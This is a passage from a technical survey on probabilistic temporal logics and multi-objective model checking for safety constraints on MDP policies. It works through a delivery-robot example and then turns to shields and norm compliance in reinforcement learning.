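The formula is true of the delivery robot because always picking "fast" meets the delivery bound and always picking "slow" meets the crash bound. But no policy meets both bounds. If the robot picks "fast" with probability x, the delivery bound requires 0.6 + 0.3x ≥ 0.8, so x must be at least 2/3. The crash bound requires 1 − 0.1x ≥ 0.95, so x must be at most 1/2.

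Mixing the two witnesses doesn't help. The mixture's delivery and crash probabilities lie between those of the two policies, so it may satisfy neither bound. With x = 0.6, for example, the robot delivers with probability 0.78 and avoids a crash with probability 0.94.

A PCTL formula cannot pick out one policy because each P quantifies over policies separately, as Forejt and colleagues point out. They say this about nested Ps, but it applies equally to two Ps side by side. Each of the two conditions can be met by some policy without any single policy meeting both.

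Requirements on every policy can be combined with "and", because if every policy meets each requirement, every policy meets them all. For example, P≥0.5(F delivered) ∧ P≥0.9(G ¬crash) is true of the delivery robot, and every policy it has meets both bounds. An engineer checking worst-case requirements therefore never encounters the two-witness problem. It arises when a designer looks for one policy that meets several requirements.

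"Every policy" does not combine with "or" in the same way. Consider

P<0.7(F delivered) ∨ P≥0.7(F delivered).

The formula means that either all policies deliver with a probability below 0.7 or all policies deliver with a probability of at least 0.7. The delivery robot has policies of both kinds, so the formula is false for it, even though each policy on its own meets one of the two conditions.

This also affects statements about trade-offs. Every policy of the delivery robot that delivers with probability at least 0.8 crashes with probability above 0.05, which an owner would want to know when deciding whether to buy a better robot. But writing this in PCTL as P<0.8(F delivered) ∨ P>0.05(F crash) gives a false formula, because "fast" violates the bound on delivery and "slow" violates the bound on crashes.

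### Why no other formula works

The obvious formula fails, but another PCTL formula might still express the requirement that a single policy meet both bounds. Two MDPs would rule this out if they satisfied exactly the same PCTL formulas but only one of them had such a policy.

The first MDP is the original delivery robot. The second gives the robot a third action, "careful", which delivers with probability 0.9 and stalls with probability 0.1. No policy in the first MDP meets both bounds, but always picking "careful" in the second does, because it delivers often enough and never crashes.

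The table gives the probability of each set of outcomes under each action. It leaves out the empty set and the set of all three outcomes, whose probabilities are always 0 and 1.

| Set of outcomes | "Fast" | "Slow" | "Careful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Crash | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stalled | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Delivered or crash | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Delivered or stalled | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
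| Crash or stalled | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In every row, the value for "careful" lies between the values for "fast" and "slow" or equals one of them. Any policy gives a weighted average of the values in a row. Adding "careful" as a third action therefore does not change the minimum or maximum over all policies, for any set of outcomes.

We still need to show, by induction on the formula, that PCTL formulas depend on nothing else. The three final states have the same labels in both MDPs and lead only back to themselves, so every formula has the same truth value there. The initial states also have the same labels. If two formulas each have the same truth value in both MDPs, then so do their negations and their conjunction.

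The only remaining case is P⋈p(ψ) in the initial state. By the induction hypothesis, the state formulas inside ψ are true in the same states of both MDPs. Every path from s0 moves to one of the three outcomes and stays there, so the same paths satisfy ψ in both MDPs, and they correspond to a set of outcomes. The probability of ψ under a policy is the probability that the outcome is in this set. The minimum and maximum of this probability over all policies are the same for both robots, and the truth of P⋈p(ψ) depends only on how one of them compares with p. Every PCTL formula is therefore true of both robots or false of both, so none can express the joint demand.

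The proof also covers PCTL*. A PCTL* path formula can be much more complicated, such as (F delivered ∧ G ¬crash) ∨ F G stalled, but there are still only three paths on which it can be true or false. It therefore picks out a set of outcomes, and the table contains every such set. For the same reason, a model checker that computes the minimum and maximum probability of any single path formula, instead of a true-or-false verdict, gives the same results for both robots.

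We can plot each policy as a point, with its delivery probability on the horizontal axis and its probability of avoiding a crash on the vertical axis. The original robot's policies form a line segment from (0.6, 1), for "slow", to (0.9, 0.9), for "fast". The third action adds the point (0.9, 1), which turns the segment into a triangle. The segment and the triangle have the same smallest enclosing rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. PCTL bounds on these two events depend only on the sides of that rectangle, but whether a single policy can meet both bounds depends on which points inside it belong to some policy.

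### Bisimulation

The limit has been known in another form for some time. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) studies when two states count as behaving alike. It uses probabilistic automata, which are MDPs that may offer several distributions under one action name, and omits the names because PCTL doesn't use them.

Probabilistic bisimulation is the strictest of the relations that matter here. Two bisimilar states have the same labels, and every action available in one can be matched in the other by an action, or a random mixture of actions, with the same probability of reaching each class of bisimilar states. Bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL and PCTL* formulas. On Markov chains, states that satisfy the same PCTL formulas are also bisimilar, but on MDPs they may not be, even if they satisfy the same PCTL* formulas.

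The counterexample by Song and colleagues has the same structure as the two robots. A state s has two actions, which lead to three differently labelled final states with probabilities (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). A state r has these two actions and a third with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The third action changes no minimum or maximum probability, so s and r satisfy the same PCTL* formulas. But no mixture of the first two actions reproduces the third. Only an equal mixture reaches the first final state with probability 0.4, and it reaches the second with probability 0.35 instead of 0.3.

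Song and colleagues also define weaker relations that match PCTL and PCTL* equivalence exactly. In ordinary bisimulation, each action needs a single counterpart that works for all sets of next states. The simplest of the new relations fixes a set of next states first and then requires a counterpart that reaches this set with at least the same probability, so different sets may have different counterparts. For the delivery robots, "fast" can stand in for "careful" when the set is "delivered", and "slow" can stand in for it when the set is "delivered or stalled". This is the two-witness problem again, since each requirement has a suitable action but no single action suits all of them.

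PCTL can distinguish two such systems once each is combined with another component. Song and colleagues combine their states s and r with a component that makes its own random move. One combination of results then has a maximum probability of 0.34 with s and 0.36 with r, so a PCTL formula with a bound of 0.34 separates them. Similarly, suppose a porter later delivers half of the parcels on stalled robots. With the original robot, parcels arrive with probability 0.9 under "fast" and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 under "slow". With the new robot, "careful" raises the maximum from 0.9 to 0.95.

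If a modeller simplifies a system before checking it by replacing a component with a smaller one that satisfies the same PCTL formulas, the results for the whole system may therefore change. Song and colleagues prove that probabilistic bisimulation is the coarsest relation within PCTL equivalence that avoids this problem, so a modeller who wants to combine components freely has to preserve more than the truth of PCTL formulas.

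Changing the model can also make the third action distinguishable in PCTL. Song and colleagues add a state after each action, the same repair that partly worked for CTL. Here the new states are "fast chosen", "slow chosen" and "careful chosen". A policy makes no choice in these states, so two probability bounds there must refer to the same distribution. The formula P≥0.8(X delivered) ∧ P≥0.95(X ¬crash) is true in "careful chosen" and false in the other two. Another formula can then require that the robot be able to reach a state where this one is true.

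But this repair detects only single actions that meet both bounds, and a policy can also mix actions. Suppose the owner of the original robot lowers the delivery target from 0.8 to 0.7 and still wants to avoid a crash with probability at least 0.95. "Fast" crashes too often and "slow" delivers too rarely, so neither extra state satisfies both bounds. The coin toss satisfies both, because it delivers with probability 0.75 and avoids a crash with probability 0.95. The repaired formula would therefore be false even though a suitable policy exists.

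### Fixing the policy first

One could reply that none of this is a defect in PCTL, because an owner who cares about one policy can build it into the model and check the formula on the induced Markov chain. There, every P refers to the same policy, "not at least 0.8" means "below 0.8", and a conjunction of two bounds requires the policy to meet both. For the coin toss, P≥0.7(F delivered) ∧ P≥0.95(G ¬crash) is true and has the meaning the owner intends.

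This reply is right for a policy that is already chosen or trained. The crash limit in the example is no longer ambiguous once the owner states that it applies to the chain induced by the robot's current policy. Checking a chain is also easier than checking an MDP, because there is nothing left to minimise or maximise. But the result holds only for that policy, so the owner has to run the check again if further training changes it.

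If a fixed policy such as the coin toss fails a demand, another policy might still meet it. The owner could check policies one by one, but even the deterministic memoryless ones soon become too many. An MDP with 20 states and two actions in each has 2²⁰ of them, more than a million. There are infinitely many randomised policies, and leaving them out can give the wrong answer. For the original robot, every x between 1/3 and 1/2 meets the demand for 0.7 and 0.95, but both deterministic policies fail it. An owner who checked only those two might conclude that the demand is impossible to meet.

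For the delivery robot, a single number describes the whole policy, so one can find these values by solving two inequalities. In a larger MDP, determining whether a single policy meets all these bounds requires a separate method, and a formula that expresses this question must be able to refer to the same policy twice. Ábrahám and colleagues therefore add policy variables to a logic related to PCTL, as do Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020) in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*.

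## Which logics can name a policy, and what does that cost?

PCTL gives each probability bound its own quantifier over policies, so two bounds cannot share a quantifier. Several other formalisms allow this. One requirement is enough to compare the formalisms: the delivery robot should deliver with probability at least 0.75 and avoid a crash with probability at least 0.95. If x is the probability of picking "fast", the delivery bound requires 0.6 + 0.3x ≥ 0.75, so x must be at least 1/2. The crash bound still requires x to be at most 1/2. Only the policy that picks "fast" and "slow" with equal probability meets both bounds.

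### Several bounds on one policy

The smallest repair leaves the temporal logic alone and puts one quantifier in front of a list of bounds:

∃π (Pr^π(F delivered) ≥ 0.75 ∧ Pr^π(G ¬crash) ≥ 0.95).

Answering such queries is called multi-objective model checking. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm that decides whether a suitable policy exists and, if so, constructs one, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. Each bound can apply to any LTL formula, but bounds cannot be nested.

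The algorithm first treats the case in which every objective is to reach some set of final states. It uses a linear program whose variables are expected numbers of visits. For a state s that is not final and an action a, y(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent is in s and picks a. For a final state t, y(t) is the probability that the agent ends up in t. The agent must leave each non-final state as often as it enters it, which gives the constraint

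Σ_a y(s, a) = α(s) + Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) · y(s′, a′),

where α(s) is the probability of starting in s. For a final state, y(t) is simply the expected number of entries, Σ_{s′,a′} P(t | s′, a′) · y(s′, a′). Each probability bound then adds one constraint: the values y(t) for its target states must add up to at least the bound.

The delivery robot visits its initial state once, so y(fast) + y(slow) = 1. It always ends in one of three final states, so avoiding a crash means reaching "delivered" or "stalled". The two bounds become

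0.9 y(fast) + 0.6 y(slow) ≥ 0.75,

0.9 y(fast) + 1.0 y(slow) ≥ 0.95.

The only solution is y(fast) = y(slow) = 0.5. To turn a solution into a policy, the algorithm divides the visits to each action by all visits to the state:

π(a | s) = y(s, a) / Σ_{a′} y(s, a′).

For the robot this gives the coin toss.

The same formula shows why these objectives need no memory. In the system with a safe and a risky procedure, consider the policy that picks the risky one with probability 0.4 on the first attempt and never again. On average, it uses the risky procedure 0.4 times and the safe one 0.6 + 0.42/0.3 = 2 times, where the first term counts the first attempt and the second counts all later ones. The formula then gives a memoryless policy that picks the risky procedure with probability 0.4/2.4 = 1/6 on every attempt. Both policies eventually succeed with probability 0.8 and fail permanently with probability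 0.2. Etessami and colleagues prove in general that if some policy meets a list of lower bounds on the probabilities of reaching final states, a memoryless policy does too, though it may have to randomise.

One technical difficulty is that an expected number of visits can be infinite, for example if the robot waits in its initial state forever. The algorithm therefore starts by removing all states from which the agent cannot reach any target. In the remaining states, the agent loses nothing by always keeping some chance of reaching a target.

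The algorithm first reduces general LTL objectives to reachability. It combines the MDP with automata for all the formulas. For each subset R of the objectives, it finds states from which the agent can satisfy every formula in R with probability 1. It adds an action to each of these states that ends the run in a new final state marked R. Satisfying objective i then means reaching a final state whose mark includes i, so the linear program applies. In the original MDP, the agent follows the resulting policy until it would take an added action, then switches to a policy that satisfies every formula in R with probability 1.

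The agent may need memory to make this switch. Etessami and colleagues give an example in which the agent can either keep returning to one place forever or leave it permanently for another, and must do each with positive probability. Only a policy with both randomness and memory can do this, because a policy that chose at random with the same odds on every visit would eventually leave.

The method also covers "or", "not" and statements about every policy. The obvious PCTL formula failed to express the claim that every delivery-robot policy that delivers with probability at least 0.8 crashes with probability above 0.05. This claim is false only if some policy delivers with probability at least 0.8 and crashes with probability at most 0.05. The linear program for finding such a policy has no solution, so the claim is true. For a complicated combination, the number of linear programs may grow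 exponentially with the length of the query, but in practice queries are short and MDPs are large.

An owner who has not settled on bounds can ask for the Pareto curve, the set of achievable results in which no probability can rise without another falling. For the delivery robot, the curve is the line segment from (0.6, 1) to (0.9, 0.9). In larger MDPs, the curve can have too many corners to list in polynomial time, even for two objectives. Approximating it to within a factor of 1 + ε takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε.

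### "The agent has a policy"

Multi-objective queries treat all open choices alike. But if a person drives a forklift in the same corridor as the robot, the robot's owner wants a policy for the robot that works whatever the driver does. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman designed for systems with several agents, separates the robot's choices from the driver's. It replaces CTL's "some path" and "all paths" with an operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which means that the agents in group A have a joint policy that guarantees a property whatever the other agents do.

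ATL can describe a single robot if chance is treated as the opponent. ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ X safe then means that some action has only safe outcomes, which CTL could not express. ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ G ¬crash means that the robot has a strategy that never leads to a crash, however long it runs. This is true of the delivery robot, which can always pick "slow", and false of the one-button robot.

Probabilistic ATL (PATL) gives chance its probabilities back and combines the new operator with PCTL's bounds. The obvious way to write the owner's demand is

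⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.75(F delivered) ∧ ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.95(G ¬crash).

This is true of the delivery robot, but it would still be true with 0.8 in place of 0.75, when no single policy meets both bounds. This is because, in the definition of ATL* that Chatterjee and colleagues use, a conjunction is true if each part is true by itself, and each ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ begins a new search for a policy. PATL uses the same rule. With only one agent, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥p(ψ) is equivalent to the PCTL formula ¬P<p(ψ), so PATL has the same two-witness problem as PCTL.

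An extension called rPATL adds expected rewards, and a later version adds equilibria. An equilibrium is a joint policy from which neither of two sides can gain by deviating alone. An equilibrium formula bounds the sum of two probabilities under one joint policy, which is weaker than bounding each probability separately. The coin toss has a delivery probability of 0.75 and a no-crash probability of 0.95, for a sum of 1.7. Always picking "fast" gives a higher sum, 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, although it crashes twice as often as the owner allows. In *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2019) developed methods for checking such equilibria and built them into PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for games.

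Stochastic game logic comes closer to what the owner needs. Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám (2025), in *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)*, point out that its probability operator quantifies only over the policies of agents that do not have one yet. A single ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ can therefore cover both bounds:

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ (P≥0.75(F delivered) ∧ P≥0.95(G ¬crash)).

The policy chosen at the start of the formula applies everywhere inside the brackets. The formula is true because of the coin toss, but changing 0.75 to 0.8 would make it false.

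Checking a formula takes much more computation in some of these logics than in others. According to *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), checking a PATL formula is in NP ∩ co-NP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. Checking stochastic game logic takes polynomial memory if policies are deterministic and memoryless, but the known method takes exponential memory if they are memoryless and may randomise.

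All this assumes that agents can see the full state, which a robot with a poor camera, for example, cannot. When agents see only part of the state, PATL*, which allows any combination of temporal operators, becomes undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every system and formula. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) notes that this holds even for one agent, if it remembers everything it has observed.

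### Policy variables

The most flexible repair is to let formulas name policies. A formula can then introduce a policy σ, refer to it in any number of bounds, and compare it with another policy. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* (Aminof, Kwiatkowska et al., 2019) defines such a logic for systems with several agents. In this logic, the owner's demand would begin "there is a policy σ such that, if the robot follows σ", and then state both bounds. The logic can also express equilibria and the independence of two events.

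HyperPCTL, the logic that Ábrahám and colleagues extended to MDPs, takes its name from hyperproperties, which relate several runs of a system to each other. A typical hyperproperty is that an attacker who times a program learns nothing about a secret key. To check it, one has to compare runs with different keys. The logic therefore needs names for separate copies of the system as well as for policies. Its grammar has four levels:

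Φ ::= ∀σ Φ | ∃σ Φ | ∀s(σ) Φ | ∃s(σ) Φ | φ

φ ::= true | a_s | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | p < p

p ::= P(ψ) | f(p, …, p)

ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U[k₁,k₂] φ

σ is a policy variable. The quantifiers ∀s(σ) and ∃s(σ) introduce a copy of the system that starts in a state s and runs under σ. The label a_s is true if that copy's current state has label a. P(ψ) is now a number instead of a true-or-false statement, so formulas can add, subtract and multiply probabilities (the function f) and compare the results. The last path operator is an "until" with a time window.

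If only the initial state has the label "init", the owner's demand is

∃σ ∀s(σ) (init_s → (P(F delivered_s) ≥ 0.75 ∧ P(G ¬crash_s) ≥ 0.95)).

Both probabilities belong to the copy s, which runs under σ, so they concern the same policy.

A shared policy also changes the meaning of "or". Ábrahám and colleagues consider the condition that a probability is either below or above 0.5. In PCTL, this requires all policies to give probabilities on the same side of 0.5. With ∀σ in front, HyperPCTL tests each policy separately, so the formula is true exactly when no policy gives a probability of 0.5. Checking even a formula about every policy can therefore require a search for one particular policy, which is much harder than finding a minimum or maximum probability.

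PHL (Probabilistic Hyper Logic), by Dimitrova and colleagues, attaches labels directly to policies. The demand becomes

∃σ (P(F delivered_σ) ≥ 0.75 ∧ P(G ¬crash_σ) ≥ 0.95).

PHL can also quantify over single paths. One example formula tests whether a car raises the probability of an accident by entering the opposite lane while another car approaches. The formula requires two deterministic policies, one that never enters the lane in that situation and one that differs only by doing so, and an accident must be more probable under the second. To state that the policies differ only in this way, the formula compares their paths step by step, which it could not do with probabilities alone.

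HyperSt², which Gerlach and colleagues introduced in 2025, brings such comparisons to games in which agents take turns. It first quantifies over starting states and then over policies for groups of agents, and it can introduce new policies in the middle of a formula. For the delivery robot, now agent 1, the demand is

∀s ⟨⟨1⟩⟩_s (init_s → (P(F delivered_s) ≥ 0.75 ∧ P(G ¬crash_s) ≥ 0.95)).

A formula with a second copy s′ can also require agent 1 to have a best policy. Agent 1 follows this policy in the first copy and any other policy in the second, while agent 2 behaves the same way in both. The probability of reaching the goal must never be lower in the first copy than in the second.

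### Why general policies are too much

All four of these logics are undecidable over policies that may use randomness and unlimited memory. Ábrahám and colleagues prove this for HyperPCTL using probabilistic Büchi automata. Such an automaton reads an infinite word, moves to a random next state at each letter, and accepts the word if it has a positive probability of visiting certain states infinitely often. No program can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts any word.

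The proof turns the automaton into an MDP whose actions are the letters, so that a policy's choices of action spell out a word. A policy could choose letters in response to the random states, whereas a word is fixed in advance. The HyperPCTL formula rules this out by requiring two copies of the MDP, run under the same policy, always to show the same letters. The rest of the formula expresses acceptance. A program that could check every HyperPCTL formula could therefore also solve the automata problem, which is known to be unsolvable, so no such program can exist.

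The owner's demand is a HyperPCTL formula, but it doesn't compare runs step by step or nest one bound inside another, so the linear program can decide it over all policies. HyperPCTL as a whole is undecidable, but this doesn't affect a designer whose constraint is a plain list of bounds.

For other formulas, researchers usually restrict which policies are allowed. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so a program can try them all. For HyperPCTL formulas with a single policy quantifier, Ábrahám and colleagues prove that the problem restricted to these policies is NP-complete in the number of states if the quantifier is existential, and coNP-complete if it is universal. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

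Their prototype translates the MDP and the formula into constraints for Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver. In one test it had to find a way to simulate a six-sided die with a fair coin. The model had only 20 states, but with 404 transitions the search took 59,785 seconds (more than 16 hours) on a laptop. It did find a correct protocol, which could be read from the solution to the constraints because a solution also contains the policy.

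Dimitrova and colleagues keep general policies and accept that some formulas will be neither proved nor refuted. To prove a formula about all pairs of policies, they replace each pair with one combined policy that sees both copies of the system. Combined policies have more information and can do everything separate pairs can, so a formula true of all combined policies is also true of all separate pairs. To refute a formula, they search for a counterexample among policies with limited memory. Both procedures work only for part of PHL.

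### What the restriction loses

The coin toss meets the owner's demand, but neither of the delivery robot's two deterministic policies does, so the demand is false under the restricted reading.

An answer of "true" to an existential formula is still reliable, since the policy that the program found also exists in the larger class. An answer of "false" shows only that no deterministic, memoryless policy works. For universal formulas, a counterexample is reliable, but "true" gives no guarantee about policies that use randomness or memory. This is a problem for safety when a designer wants a guarantee that covers everything a learning agent might do.

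Randomness without memory is not always enough either. In the example from Ábrahám and colleagues, the agent that must reach a goal with probability exactly 0.5 needs both.

Gerlach and colleagues prove that HyperSt² becomes decidable if policies may randomise but have at most k memory states, for any fixed k. This covers both cases. The coin toss needs k = 1, and the agent that must reach its goal with probability 0.5 needs k = 2, with one memory state for the first step and one for all later steps. However, the user has to choose k in advance, and if no policy with k memory states works, one with k + 1 still might.

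The proof translates the problem into equations over the real numbers. For a memoryless policy, the probability v(s) of reaching a goal from s satisfies

v(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′).

Both π and v are unknown, and the equation multiplies them. Algorithms can solve systems of such polynomial equations and inequalities, but they are far slower than linear programming. Multi-objective model checking avoids the product because its variable y(s, a) combines the number of visits with the probability of the action.

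For deterministic memoryless policies, Gerlach and colleagues show that checking a HyperSt² formula takes at most exponential time and is at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. If the number of state quantifiers is fixed, polynomial memory is also enough. Aminof and colleagues find a similar split for probabilistic strategy logic, which is undecidable if agents remember everything but decidable if they don't. The decision procedure needs memory exponential in system size and triple-exponential in formula length, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

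### Comparisons that stay affordable

*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) studies a useful class of formulas whose expressiveness lies between that of a list of bounds and a full hyperlogic. These formulas compare weighted sums of probabilities, possibly from different starting states and under different policies. Comparisons can be joined by "and", so lists of bounds on one policy are a special case. The probabilities can be of reaching a set of states, avoiding it, or visiting it infinitely often or only finitely often.

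Suppose the owner sets no fixed limits but wants deliveries to be at least ten times as probable as crashes:

∃π Pr^π(F delivered) ≥ 10 · Pr^π(F crash).

For the delivery robot this means 0.6 + 0.3x ≥ x, so x can be at most 6/7. To check such a formula, the algorithm gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and −10 for a crash, and computes the highest expected reward of any policy. The formula is true if that reward is at least 0. For equalities, the algorithm also computes the lowest expected reward. If one policy gives an expected reward above 0 and another gives one below 0, some mixture of the two gives exactly 0.

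This works over all policies, including those with memory and randomness, because once the policies are fixed, the program can compute each probability separately on the original MDP. To make HyperPCTL's step-by-step comparisons, the program must run copies of the MDP side by side, which multiplies the number of states.

Gerlach and colleagues test the method on von Neumann's trick for getting fair results from a biased coin, which is to toss twice, use the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. The two outcomes are equally likely if the bias never changes. In their version, a policy picks the probability of 0 for each toss, anywhere between 0.59 and 0.61. They find that the two outcomes are then not always equally likely, but their probabilities never differ by more than 0.1.

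The computational complexity depends on small details of the formula. Deciding whether one policy can reach the same target with equal probability from several starting states is NP-complete. Deciding whether several targets can be reached with equal probability from one state takes polynomial time if each target may have its own policy. If all targets must share one policy, the problem is PSPACE-hard, but the algorithm is exponential only in the number of different targets. A typical safety constraint has two or three targets, so this is not much of an obstacle. On benchmarks that also fit the more general logics, the prototype was orders of magnitude faster than existing tools.

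The table compares these formalisms on the owner's demand. "Simple policies" are deterministic and memoryless.

| Formalism | One policy across several bounds? | Decidability | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective queries | yes, if no bound is nested | polynomial in the MDP, all policies | PRISM, Storm |
| PATL, rPATL | no; equilibrium formulas bound only a sum | PATL: NP ∩ co-NP | PRISM-games (rPATL) |
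| Stochastic game logic | yes | polynomial memory for simple policies; exponential memory for memoryless randomised ones | none known |
| Relational properties (2026) | yes | decidable over all policies, often in polynomial time | prototype based on Storm |
| Probabilistic strategy logic | yes | undecidable with full memory; decidable without it | none known |
| HyperPCTL | yes | undecidable; NP-complete for one ∃ over simple policies | prototype using Z3 and Storm |
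| PHL | yes | undecidable; decidable for simple policies | partial procedures to prove or refute |
| HyperSt² | yes | undecidable; decidable with at most k memory states | none known |

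## How can a constraint speak of one action, or of what an agent ought to do?

A formula that can refer to a policy may still be unable to refer to an action. The delivery robot's owner might want to forbid the action "fast" near a hospital ward because it is noisy, regardless of the risk of a crash. PCTL cannot express this rule because no label records which action the robot took.

### Swapping the names

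Suppose a technician swaps the names of the robot's two actions. "Fast" now delivers with probability 0.6 and otherwise stalls, while "slow" delivers with probability 0.9 and otherwise crashes. The swap changes the statement "fast never crashes" from false to true, but it doesn't change the truth value of any PCTL formula.

This is because swapping the names in any policy for the original robot also gives a policy for the second robot that assigns every path the same probability. The two robots' policies therefore match one to one, and any path formula has the same possible probabilities for both. A PCTL bound depends only on those probabilities. The argument also covers LTL, CTL and HyperPCTL, because a policy variable ranges over the same matching policies.

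PCTL cannot refer to a particular action because of how researchers define the model. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), for example, labels belong to states, and actions appear only in the transition probabilities. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives PCTL separate operators for the minimum and maximum probability, but swapping the names of two actions changes neither value.

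This matters for rules about what the agent does, such as "stop at a red light". An owner who cares only about outcomes can ignore it.

### Three ways to bring actions back

A modeller can record the last action in the state. The delivery robot then has separate final states for delivery by "fast" and by "slow", and the crash state carries the label "fast". The formula P≤0(F (fast ∧ crash)) is false for the original robot, because always picking "fast" gives this event a probability of 0.1. The formula is true after the swap. Recording actions this way makes the model larger, since each state may need one copy for every action that can lead to it.

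This formula concerns the probability that the robot picks "fast" and then crashes. For the coin toss that probability is 0.05, although "fast" leads to a crash with probability 0.1. To express the risk of the action alone, the modeller needs the extra states from the previous repairs, such as "fast chosen", which the robot enters before the random outcome occurs. The formula P≥1(G (fast chosen → P≤0.05(X crash))) requires that the probability of crashing after choosing "fast" never exceed 0.05. Each decision now takes two steps instead of one, so the modeller must also adjust every "next" and every deadline.

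Another option is a logic with action modalities, which are operators that contain an action's name. The formula [fast] Φ is true in a state if Φ holds in every state that "fast" can lead to. For the original robot, [slow] ¬crash is true and [fast] ¬crash is false, and the swap reverses both. The operator covers only one step, and what happens afterwards depends on the policy again, so a probability bound in Φ still needs either the universal or the fixed-policy reading.

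The third way leaves the logic as it is and computes a number for each action. Let m(s) be the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve from state s. The value of an action a in s is

Q(s, a) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′).

This is the risk of taking action a now and then acting as safely as possible. For the delivery robot, m is 1 in the final state "crash" and 0 in the other two final states, so Q(s0, fast) = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 and Q(s0, slow) = 0. Shields compare such values with a threshold to decide which actions to allow.

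The value is calculated as if the robot will make the safest choices from then on. Suppose the robot has two parcels to deliver, one after the other. Before the first delivery, "fast" has a value of 0.1, because the robot could still pick "slow" for the second. Before the second delivery, "fast" again has a value of 0.1. But a robot that picks "fast" both times crashes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19.

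### Obligations in LTL

"Stop at a red light" also differs from the earlier constraints because it is a norm, a rule about what an agent ought to do. A norm remains valid even when an agent breaks it. Deontic logics have special operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. Designers usually build shields from LTL formulas, and LTL has no such operators.

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) asked whether LTL could express norms anyway. They write O(p | q) for "p is obligatory when q". A path violates this obligation if it contains a state where q is true and p is false, and complies otherwise.

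They prove that no LTL operator can stand for O(p | q), "p is obligatory when q". Suppose one did, and the resulting formula was true of exactly the paths that comply with the obligation. Its negation would then stand for "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. No path can violate a permission, so every path complies with it. A path that complies with the obligation would therefore satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible. The proof assumes only that some path complies with some obligation.

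The contradiction arises because negation works differently for compliance than for truth. Although a statement and its negation cannot both be true, a path can comply with both a duty to stop and its negation, a permission not to stop.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore no longer require an operator and use LTL only to describe the paths that comply. For O(p | q), the formula G (q → p) picks out these paths, which is enough for a shield or a learning algorithm. The formula doesn't express that a duty exists, since a car that happened to stop at every red light in a city without traffic laws would also satisfy G (red → stop).

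Real norms have exceptions and can override one another. The designer can write an exception into a norm's condition, so that a duty to do p except in emergencies becomes a duty to do p when there is no emergency. For larger sets of norms, Neufeld and colleagues automate this. For every combination of labels, their algorithm uses a theorem prover for deontic logic to find which duties apply. It marks a combination as bad if any of these duties is unmet, and the final LTL formula forbids every bad combination. With n labels there are 2ⁿ combinations, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

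### The red light

This algorithm fails for norms about actions. The car has a duty to stop at a red light, but "stop" is an action and no state is labelled with it. The theorem prover cannot derive that the car stops, so the algorithm marks every state with a red light as bad, even if the car is about to brake. With a ban on drinking while driving, the algorithm does not flag a state in which the agent is driving, even though drinking there would break the rule.

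Neufeld and colleagues add a second algorithm that tests each action in each combination of labels. If an action fulfils the duties in a state marked as bad, the algorithm removes the mark and makes the action mandatory there. If an action breaks a duty in a state that looked harmless, the algorithm prohibits it. An LTL formula still cannot name the action, so it describes the action by the labels before and after it.

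They tried this on a game in which a merchant crosses a forest, collects wood and ore, and sells them at a market. One norm allows the merchant to pick up wood only if it isn't carrying any. Picking up wood leads from a state labelled "at_wood" to one labelled "at_collected", so the formula is

G ((at_wood ∧ has_wood) → ¬X at_collected).

No other action causes this change of labels, so the formula works as intended. A second norm also restricts cutting down trees, which changes the label from "at_tree" to "at_wood". But walking from a cell with a tree to a neighbouring cell that already has wood causes the same change, so the formula would also stop a merchant who carries wood from taking that step.

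Including the action among the labels avoids this. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) let the automaton for a formula read the agent's action along with the labels of its state. A formula such as F (at_tree ∧ extract) then refers only to cutting wood.

### Duties that arise from a violation

Bandits attack the merchant in dangerous cells, where it can fight, try to escape, or negotiate by giving up its goods. A "pacifist" merchant should stay out of dangerous cells, but if it is in one, it should negotiate. The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises only when the agent has violated another duty.

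A single LTL formula cannot treat both norms properly. If it requires full compliance, the merchant may never enter a dangerous cell, so the second norm has no effect. Neufeld and colleagues also define weak compliance, which lets an agent violate the first norm as long as it then fulfils the second, but then the first norm usually has no effect. They compare this to the rules "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently", which under weak compliance would permit any murder done gently.

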